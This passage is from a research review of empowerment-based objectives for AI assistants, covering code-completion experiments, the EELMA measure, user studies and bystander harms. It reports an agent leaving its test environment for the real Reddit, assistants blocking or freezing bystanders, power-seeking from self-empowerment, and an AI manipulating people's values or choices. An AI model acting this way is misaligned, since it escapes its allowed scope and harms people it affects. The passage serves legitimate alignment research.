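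The other gap is that Empower, unlike ESR, has no reward to add up over the long run. It selects text once, before training, and then trains the assistant to imitate that text. Training does not test whether the person has more influence after accepting a suggestion.

There is still reason to expect that they would. Suppose a person has to type ten routine tokens, each with 0.1 bits of influence, before a decision with 2 bits. With γ = 0.9, the routine tokens contribute 0.65 bits and the delayed decision contributes 0.70, for a discounted total of 1.35 bits. If the assistant types the routine tokens, the person reaches the decision immediately and it contributes the full 2 bits, assuming the suggestion is right and takes no time to check.

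### Tests with simulated programmers

For training, Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. They said their method needs only text written by people, but in the experiments a language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the programs. It attempted each problem once, and the researchers kept the attempts whether or not they worked.

Gemma also simulated the programmer in the tests, which used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition problems. In each round, the assistant received the code so far, but not the problem, and suggested a continuation. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected the suggestion, then added up to 10 tokens. Each program could take at most 50 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, both to write the training programs and to simulate the programmer.

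The researchers compared Empower with two kinds of assistant. Some were trained by supervised fine-tuning to produce the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30, regardless of how predictable the text was. Others had no extra training, and some of these had a limit on the length of their suggestions. The table gives the share of problems solved for some of these assistants. The standard errors are one to two percentage points.

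| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 19.8% |
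| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 17.4% |

Empower had the highest pass rate in every row. Ellis and colleagues reported an average improvement of 192% over supervised fine-tuning, but their own pass rates don't support that figure. Averaged over the three assistants, the improvement over fine-tuning on 20 tokens is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the largest single improvement, 191% for the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, is close to that. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, no longer includes the 192% figure.

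Supervised fine-tuning is also a weak baseline. In four of the six rows it did worse than the untrained model, possibly because it trains the assistant to guess 20 tokens even when the person's intent is unclear. Empower improves on the best alternative in each row, including alternatives not in the table, by 10% to 151%. The smallest improvement, for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer, is only two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

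The researchers also measured how often the programmer accepted suggestions, but acceptance turned out to be a poor guide to success. With the Llama programmer and the Llama assistant, limiting the untrained model to 10 tokens led to an acceptance rate of 54%, against 32% for Empower, although the pair solved far fewer problems. The researchers therefore proposed a score that also takes account of the programmer's effort:

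discounted pass rate = (1 if the program is correct, otherwise 0) × 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

For example, a correct program scores 0.84 if the programmer read 200 suggested tokens and wrote 300. Empower also had the highest average on this score. With Gemma and the Llama assistant, it averaged 0.150, and no alternative exceeded 0.057.

The experiments did not test the programmer working alone, so the pass rates do not show how much any assistant helped. They also did not test an untrained assistant that stops when its own confidence drops. All the alternatives had fixed, random or unrestricted output lengths, so the results do not show whether the special training matters or whether any assistant that stops when unsure would do as well.

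### A study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to each solve one of two short Python problems, one about a player crossing a grid with lava and the other about a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew it. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One had Empower training with η = 4, and the other had no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens. The researchers chose these versions because people tended to prefer them in a pilot study.

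| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The researchers give a p-value of 0.015 for the preference. This matches a one-sided binomial test: if people had no preference, 14 or more of 18 would choose Empower 1.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts equally strong preferences the other way, gives about 0.03. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower is wide, from 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24).

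Participants were also more likely to accept a suggestion from Empower (p = 0.0002). A simple test that treats every suggestion as independent gives about the same p-value, but that assumption exaggerates the certainty because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

Both assistants had low acceptance rates. Multiplying these rates by the number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. If accepted suggestions were of average length, Empower supplied about 730 characters per person and the untrained model about 1,690. On the same assumption, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained model, so they may have deleted fewer of Empower's characters only because its suggestions were shorter. Still, 17 of the 18 participants ranked Empower as the assistant whose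 work they had to delete less often.

Participants may therefore have liked Empower because it interrupted them less, rather than because it stopped in the right places. Comparing it with an assistant whose suggestions were as short and infrequent would help to separate these explanations. Participants had also spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before trying the assistants and had probably made many of the important decisions, so the study was not a strong test of leaving decisions to the person.

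In their lay summary for ICML, the researchers write that, to their knowledge, these are the first results showing that an assistant can be trained to empower a person in a real setting. Participants preferred the assistant, but the published results do not include an estimate of participants' influence, how many solved the problem, or how quickly. Preference is an imperfect substitute for these measures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that, in chatbots, optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine long-term empowerment.

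Applying Empower to agents that write whole programs would also require changes. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could act automatically whenever the person would predictably take the same action. But a short instruction leaves many choices in a long program unsettled, so even a good program would have a tiny probability as a whole. With a fixed probability threshold, the agent would therefore stop almost immediately, unless it measured the predictability of larger decisions instead of individual tokens.

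### Leaving a gap instead of stopping

A theory that doesn't mention empowerment can lead to a similar assistant. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3 million interactions between programmers and a code-completion system. In 61% of cases, the programmer either edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. The suggestions often had the right structure but a few wrong details.

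Their assistant leaves a marked gap where it is unsure and continues with the predictable text after it. For example, it might write a loop but leave the number of repetitions blank. The programmer can jump to the gap with the tab key. Empower would have to stop at the gap, because it can only suggest text up to the first difficult choice.

Zhu and colleagues compare the expected effort of the two options. Suppose that filling a gap costs the programmer C₁ and correcting a wrong guess costs C₂, which is larger. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability P, guessing costs C₂ × (1 − P) on average, so leaving a gap is better when

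P < 1 − C₁/C₂

If correcting an error takes four times as much effort as filling a gap, the assistant should guess only when it is at least 75% sure.

The researchers also turn this into an entropy threshold, but that version assumes all the candidates are equally likely. If one token has a probability of 80% and a thousand others share the remaining 20%, the entropy is high (2.7 bits), even though guessing is the better option. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider a fixed threshold unworkable, partly because the effort needed to fix an error depends on where it occurs. They instead trained models on real edits and then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on editing effort. This reduced expected editing effort by 19% to 50%.

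This result makes Empower's behaviour look more sensible, but it also makes that behaviour weaker evidence for empowerment, because an assistant that only tries to save the programmer effort also has a reason to leave uncertain choices alone. Telling the two theories apart would require cases where they predict different behaviour, such as an easily corrected guess about an important decision.

### Measuring a language model's own influence

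Song and colleagues measure the empowerment of the language model itself, not of a person using it, and they do not train the model to increase it. They wanted to evaluate agents without writing a test for every ability. Their algorithm, EELMA, adapts ESR's vectors to text. It uses a pretrained language model to convert an agent's recorded observations and actions into vectors, then learns how strongly each action predicts later observations.

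The conversion matters because text can describe the same situation in many ways. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions in a small gridworld, a method that counts distinct observations had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. However, EELMA uses only the half of ESR's matching exercise that picks a future for each moment, so its estimates can be off by a different amount at each moment. Some estimates are negative, although true empowerment can't be. In puzzles where the researchers could calculate empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimated and true values was still between 0.80 and 0.94.

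In these puzzles, changes that made agents more successful also tended to raise their empowerment. Without the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward fell too.

Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. On web-browsing tasks, the rank correlation was 0.39 overall but differed widely between kinds of website. It was between 0.83 and 0.94 within each of the four kinds except shopping sites, though with only four models there were few independent comparisons.

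The results also depend on how reward is defined. Song and colleagues discounted it, so an agent earned less for a task that took more steps. OpenAI's o3 completed a larger share of tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four kinds of website, but it took longer and usually earned less discounted reward. GPT-4o, the faster agent, had higher estimated empowerment on all four, including the three where o3 completed more tasks.

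Influence over irrelevant things can also raise the estimate. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 41% of its attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. Leaving gave it high empowerment but did not help with the tasks. In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models had more empowerment and more reward on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands that each produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

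These failures resemble the problem with Empower's derivation. In both cases the outcome is text, so actions can have a large measured influence without helping with the task.

EELMA may be more useful for spotting moments when an agent gains access to something. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shopping site. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents for increases in estimated empowerment, without listing every dangerous action in advance. Ellis and colleagues give a reason to do so, warning that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment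 instead of the user's would create a power-seeking agent.

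## When a person's influence and their wishes diverge

An assistant rewarded only for increasing its user's influence can still work against the user, because people often want things that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of the approach and gives the example of a family choosing to have a child. Parents of a baby have far fewer choices of holiday, so such an assistant could hinder people who want a child from having one.

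Myers and colleagues maximise effective empowerment, which helps in some cases because it depends on what people actually do and so should favour the states they want over all the states they could reach. A couple who went to the same beach every year, and can still go there with a baby, lose no effective influence over their holidays. But if they used to choose among eight places equally often, and with a baby they choose equally between two, their effective empowerment over holidays falls too, from 3 bits to 1, because they were using the options they gave up. Parents also gain a great deal of influence over the child's life, so whether their total effective empowerment rises or falls depends on which outcomes are counted.

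### Giving up options on purpose

Commitments are a harder case because their purpose is to remove options. Suppose someone is saving for a van and asks the assistant to lock the savings account for a year. Each month there is a 30% chance that they will give in and withdraw some money. If the outcome is next month's balance, this choice gives them 0.88 bits of influence, and the lock reduces it to zero. Someone who never touches their savings has no effective influence over the balance by this measure, so the lock changes nothing for them. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore object to the lock only when the person might otherwise withdraw money, which is when the lock is useful.

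A longer horizon can lead the assistant to make this particular commitment. Suppose the lock lets the person buy the van after a year and have 2 bits of influence a month from then on, while without the lock they can never afford it and stay at 0.88 bits a month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the total is 8.8 bits without the lock and 5.6 with it, so the assistant leaves the account open. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 88 and 177, so it locks the account. The assistant's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.93.

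Some commitments limit a person's options without ever giving them more in return. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a powerful AI could benefit people by empowering them, without a detailed model of their values. One commenter on the essay mentioned tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both groups accept temporary near-helplessness for something they care about. The commenter also pointed to the AvE copilot that hovered in Lunar Lander instead of landing.

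Cannell replied that Lunar Lander is too short a game to show which plan is most empowering. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot could live for years after touching down, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. He also described the submarine trip as trading money for knowledge and a good story. But he accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home does sacrifice long-term empowerment for short-term pleasure. The commenter answered that the horizon is hard to set, because the assistant prevents the landing if it is too short and never lets the person spend their money if it is too long.

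### Influence without benefit

Measured influence can also rise without helping anyone. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons at every step, choosing each half the time, and neither button does anything. An assistant then starts watching the buttons and immediately slides a cup left or right to match each press. The person now has 1 bit of influence over the next state, as much as a choice between two open doors would give them, but gains nothing from controlling where the cup goes.

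ESR's objective uses a random future state, which weakens this trick because later presses move the cup again. With γ = 0.9, there is only a 10% chance that the process stops while the cup still shows a given press, and the influence of that press falls to 0.007 bits. But the assistant can get round this by setting aside a new cup for each press and never moving it again. Each press can then be read from every later state, so its influence is the full bit however far ahead the sampled state is.

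Cannell discusses a related problem for agents that seek influence over their own sensor readings. Such an agent could sit in front of a mirror, or type into a program that repeats whatever it receives. He proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead. This doesn't stop the copying assistant, because the cups are part of the world.

A commenter on the essay imagined a more extreme version, in which an AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Encryption loses no information, so the person has enormous influence but no idea how to use it. Mutual information doesn't change when someone relabels the outcomes, as long as different outcomes keep different labels. An assistant could therefore rewire a person's light switches every night without lowering their measured influence, provided the wiring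 counts as part of the current state.

A realistic model of what people can work out would help with the box. Cannell notes that anyone could type a sequence of keystrokes today that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can compute the sequence, so a sensible measure should leave it out. Such a model would not help with the cups, since the person can easily see what the buttons do.

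A designer could remove the cups from the observations that the person and the assistant share, so that moving them earns no reward. But the assistant then couldn't see the cups and might knock them over. Hiding information can also make things worse if the assistant controls what is hidden, as with the robot that keeps its camera pointed at the person's hands.

Another remedy is to restrict which variables count towards empowerment, as Ji and colleagues did, while the policy still observes everything. When all 42 variables in their football environment counted, including joint angles, the four-legged robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there until it was time to carry out a skill. When only the ball's position counted, the robot went to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions.

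Choosing the variables for an assistant takes some knowledge of what the person cares about, and it still leaves a loophole. If the cups are included because the person is making tea, the assistant can go back to sliding them around.

### Handing over a task

People often want an assistant to do a job for them, but this can remove their influence over it. Suppose a person has ten books to put away, one per step, and each could equally well go on either of two shelves. Each placement gives the person 1 bit of influence and has a lasting effect, so with γ = 0.9 the whole job is worth 6.5 bits. If the assistant chooses the shelves itself and puts the books away while the person naps, the person has no influence over where they go. An assistant rewarded for the person's influence would leave the books for them.

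The result is different if the person can use a single instruction, which counts as an action, to say where each book should go, and the assistant starts on the next step. The person is then choosing among 1,024 arrangements, and the instruction's influence on the random future state is 5.9 bits. This is slightly less than 6.5 because the work starts one step later, but the person has the remaining steps free for something else. The measure therefore supports delegation when people specify the result and discourages it when they leave the decisions to the assistant, even though people who hire an accountant, for example, usually want to leave most of the decisions to the accountant.

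Predictable work, such as the routine code that Empower completes, is easier to hand over to an assistant. But some jobs people most want to hand over involve many choices they find tedious.

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of chatbot use, judges disempowerment by whether the result fits the person's values. It does not count deference as disempowering in itself, nor the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. In its example, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. They are disempowered if the draft misstates their position, even though they could have written the comment themselves, but not if it states their position well. Mutual information cannot distinguish between the two drafts.

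### Guessing, asking or keeping options open

Reward inference can handle delegation and commitment, since a request to lock an account is strong evidence of what the person wants. It typically fails by acting on a wrong estimate, as when Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant left a box on the goal. Empowerment avoids that mistake but makes others that evidence of the person's wishes doesn't correct. Even if the person asks for the lock every day, the assistant's reward for keeping the account open stays the same unless the request changes how the person acts.

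How much this matters depends on how easily the assistant can find out the goal. Suppose boxes block ten doors, the person wants to use one of them, and the assistant needs five minutes to clear each door. If it clears them in random order without knowing which one the person wants, they wait 27.5 minutes on average. If it first asks a question that takes one minute, they wait six minutes, and asking saves time on average as long as it takes less than 22.5 minutes. With only two doors, the average wait without asking is 7.5 minutes, so asking saves time only if it takes less than 2.5. Asking is therefore most useful when there are many options and the person can easily name the one they want, and less useful when they don't yet know or when answering is more trouble than the help is worth.

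Now suppose the assistant can't ask but can guess the right door from the person's movements 90% of the time. If it clears only the door it guesses, one person in ten remains stuck. If it then clears the others too, nobody remains stuck and the average wait is 7.5 minutes.

The last assistant acts on its current beliefs about the person's reward, as an assistance game recommends. With no evidence about the goal, its best option is to open as many doors as possible, as an empowerment assistant would. As evidence comes in, it concentrates on the doors the person is likely to want open. So empowerment can stand in for the unknown reward until the assistant learns more.

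Cannell defends a version of this view for the distant future. Human values change, so errors in any model of them grow over time, and forecasts must allow for many possible values. He argues that maximising empowerment is equivalent to maximising expected value under that uncertainty, at least for a wide class of values. The equivalence is doubtful if some goals are much more likely than others, since Ji and colleagues proved that influence may not increase reward in that case.

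Treating empowerment as a stand-in for a person's wishes also suggests that an assistant has good reason to keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants and a mistake would be hard to reverse. If it clears a door the person doesn't need, it wastes five minutes, but if it locks an account because it misheard a request, the person loses access to their money for a year. The reason to keep options open is much weaker once the person has clearly asked for the account to be locked.

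### What users approve of

Chatbot developers infer what people want largely from ratings of answers. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether users give higher ratings to conversations that could undermine their judgement. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write messages to a romantic interest that the user sends unchanged.

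The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient, because random guesses would fall within one level about 63% of the time if all four levels were equally common.

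The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table gives the rates from the December conversations and compares the share of thumbs up with the average for the rated sample.

| What is distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs that it happened |
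|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

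The last column shows where approval fails. Some users noticed the harm and regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written, with comments like "it wasn't me", and conversations with signs of distorted action had lower ratings. But people who had adopted a false belief mostly continued to believe it and gave higher ratings than average, so approval can reward harm that users don't notice.

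These comparisons do not show that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because users chose which conversations to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, which is used in chatbot training to predict which answers people prefer. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then used the model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it did not select against disempowering ones, though it did not favour them as users appeared to.

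Influence might be a better signal for the scripted messages. Someone who sends a chatbot's words unchanged controls only what they ask for and whether to send the result. An assistant rewarded for the user's influence would have a reason to leave more of the wording to them, before they had anything to regret. But it would have no reason to correct a false belief. A user who ends a relationship or confronts a supposed conspirator has a large effect on what happens next, and the measure does not depend on whether they understood the situation.

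Nobody measured influence in these conversations, so the study cannot show which signal would have done better overall, but it does give a reason to distrust approval collected on the spot. Unlike influence, approval contains some information about what people want, so collecting it later seems more promising than replacing it with influence, although delayed approval would still miss users who never discover that they were misled. The researchers similarly suggest learning from long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time. They also want preference models to take empowerment, as they define it, into account.

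### Empowerment as an aim for powerful AI

This divergence matters more if empowerment is the main goal of an AI more capable than people. Cannell bases his case for such a goal on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals need many of the same things, such as health, money and knowledge. He argues that as an agent looks further ahead, the plan that gives it the most power approaches the plan that best serves its goals, whatever they are. An AI that empowers people would therefore serve their long-term values without having to know them. For short-term wishes, he suggests adding a learned model of what people want, which is why the title says "almost".

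Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would be against people using their power, because using it leaves them with less. The objection applies most directly to potential empowerment, which counts money in the bank as long as the person could spend it. Ji and colleagues describe their agents as accruing empowerment with one policy and spending it with another, and only the first policy has potential empowerment as its reward. Effective empowerment doesn't count money that is never spent, but it is higher for many small, varied purchases than for one large one. If every purchase is a choice among four equally likely items, ten small purchases are worth 20 bits before discounting, while a single purchase that uses up all the money is worth 2 bits.

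Steiner also worried that an AI that wants people to be powerful would prefer them to want power for its own sake, and that they would all end up alike wherever they started. He compared changing values to rivers, too many of which lead to the ocean. Another commenter contrasted an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be more power-hungry. Either way, the person may have more power from Tuesday onwards.

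Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively itself than by changing people, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity to empower them at all. Steiner replied that identity would then be only a constraint, and the AI would still change everything the constraint allowed. This worry is more serious for effective empowerment, which an assistant could raise by making someone with settled habits less predictable.

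The two sides also disagree about how much of what people value is empowerment. Cannell traces curiosity, status and fun to it and regards sex as the main exception. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, a reply from November 2022, adds raising children and helping relatives to the exceptions. It also argues that most human drives only approximate empowerment. Fear of heights, for instance, protects people from disabling falls, but they feel it without calculating their future options. Such approximations tend to fail in new environments, so an AI that pursued empowerment itself could pursue different things for people than they want for themselves.

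A person's influence and their wishes could diverge over having children. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted to a narrow group of people might seek to end reproduction, although he expects this to be less likely if the AI empowers humanity in general. Myers and colleagues give ending reproduction as an example of what an assistant must not do.

The commenter JenniferRM raised the case of someone who decides to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell replied that a well-aligned AI should prevent suicide anyway. He imagined a man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour and who, before the illness, would have wanted the AI to step in. That argument is convincing for wishes caused by a treatable illness, but it doesn't cover every considered decision, and another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. JenniferRM added that people who had to negotiate with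 the AI over dying would also have to negotiate over any smaller reduction in their power. JenniferRM instead proposed an AI that offers people ways to become more powerful and acts only with their permission. Under that rule, the saver who asks for a locked account would get one.

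## Effects on other people and objectives for many people

Asking the user's permission does not protect other people who share the space. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organise their own work. The assistant obstructs them unintentionally, because its reward does not take them into account. The paper calls such people bystanders and measures how much influence they lose because of the assistant.

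### What a bystander loses

Let J_B(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, when the assistant follows the policy π. The bystander disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

where π_ref is a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the random one.

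Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander depends on the reference it is compared with. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves it because freeing the bystander doesn't help the user. A random assistant would probably move the box eventually, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering by comparison. If the reference were an empty room with no assistant, leaving the box in place would not count as disempowering the bystander.

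Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which disempowerment must occur. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve from the same state. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, added up over time with discounting. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

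if η × δ_B > ε, then D_B > 0

A typical trade-off action clears space for the user by closing a doorway that the bystander needs. Suppose the trained assistant takes four extra trade-off actions, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If everything else adds back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

The proof only subtracts the gains from the losses and does not use δ_U. The cost of an action includes its later consequences, so the costs of successive actions can count the same loss more than once, and ε has to be large enough to allow for this. Averaging the cost over just the trained assistant's possible first actions gives D_B exactly, so anyone who could check the theorem's condition could calculate the disempowerment directly.

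### Four hundred small rooms

The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds inspired partly by AvE's box puzzle, to find out how often assistants disempower bystanders. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal square, earn 1 point on arrival and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move the boxes that block both of them.

The researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although according to their appendix this assistant observes the user's goal. The generator always puts boxes next to the user, so the results cover layouts in which the user needs help. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant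 disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of two to five percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that harms the bystander.

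They also have a hypothesis about the gap between 27% and 96%. For the goal-inference assistant, the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes the interference. The empowerment assistant gets its reward from simulated futures in which the bystander moves at random, so the reward already allows for those movements and the assistant has less to gain from stopping them.

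If this is right, the low figure may be due more to the simulation than to empowerment. The simulated futures last only three steps, everyone moves at random after the first action, and only a person's own final position counts. A more accurate reward would account for where the bystander was actually heading, which could bring back the incentive to freeze them. The reference also differs between rows, and it is lower where the random assistant can freeze the bystander, because it will presumably do so sometimes. The researchers estimate the bystander's influence in the same way, so their figures describe what a randomly moving person could do from the bystander's position, while the formal definition uses the bystander's actual behaviour.

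The empowerment assistant still did harm in many layouts. In one where it could only push boxes, the harm developed as follows:

1. The assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal.
2. It had no way of pulling them back.
3. It moved onto the bystander's goal square and stayed there for the rest of the episode.
4. The bystander kept trying to reach the square and failed. A new goal appears only after a person reaches the old one, so the bystander could not earn any more points.

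The goal-inference assistant did not block the bystander in this way. The researchers think this is because it chose actions that brought the user closer to a particular square, so it was less likely to end up on the bystander's goal by accident.

### Adding the bystander to the reward

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B. The researchers tested this in 110 other layouts of the version of the game with a key. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

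The joint objective gives both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge there is no agreed way to choose the weights. The assistant would also need to know which actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

A loss measured in bits also does not show what the bystander can no longer do. For this reason, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which compares several measures of power, finds empowerment unsuitable for an index of lost control. It considers the closest recent alternative to be the measures that Heitzig and Potham proposed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which are based on the goals a person could reach.

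### Power as the ability to reach goals

In August 2026, the same two researchers revised their proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI system needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a list of each person's possible goals, and a model of how people would act if they had each goal. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden.

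The objective has four layers:

1. **Capability.** C(g) is 1 if the person has already reached goal g. Otherwise it is γ_h times the expected capability in the next state. It is therefore the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they tried.
2. **Individual power.** I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. The researchers favour ζ = 2.
3. **Present power of everyone.** P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all people and ξ is greater than 0.
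4. **Long-term power.** L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γ_r^u × 2^(−ηP_u))^ρ ], where P_u is everyone's present power u steps from now, and η and ρ are greater than 0.

The AI then chooses actions with a higher expected L more often, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest. The researchers prefer this softer rule because the model may be wrong and the formula probably misses some aspects of power.

The researchers derive most of these formulas from requirements, as welfare economists do. For individual power, the requirements include that the names of the goals don't matter, that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and that power over two unconnected situations adds up. These requirements and a preference for reliable outcomes lead to the logarithm in the second layer. The requirements for capability are less restrictive, so the researchers chose the easiest formula that fits them.

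The preference for reliability is one way this measure of power differs from mutual information. Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes. Leaving out discounting and any goal the person has already reached, their power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Now suppose they choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes that the other cannot produce. They can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits. The mutual information between choice and outcome can reach 1 bit in both cases.

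A larger difference is that mutual information counts influence over things that have no bearing on any of the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, give an example with four possible goals, seven switches and three steps. One assistant makes the switches respond to the person but blocks the way to every goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so their potential empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. Another assistant disables the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like. The person can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised potential empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block the goals, although the other assistant scores higher on the goal-based measure.

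However, the goal-based measure depends on the list of goals. In the earlier hall example, the assistant can either clear the way to the garden or unlock 14 storerooms that the person never wants to enter. If every room is on the list, unlocking the storerooms gives the person 16 reachable goals and clearing the garden door gives them three, so an assistant using this measure also unlocks the storerooms. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a badly chosen list can distort the measure, and suggests that the AI could weight goals by probabilities that it updates as it learns about the person. This would bring back some reward inference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI maximising this measure could manipulate the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

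### Three rules and three choices

The researchers require the third layer's formula to treat everyone alike and to give a higher total when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. They also require that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, which keeps the focus on people with little power.

Suppose the user and a neighbour share a building, and each can reliably reach two rooms. The assistant has time for only one job:

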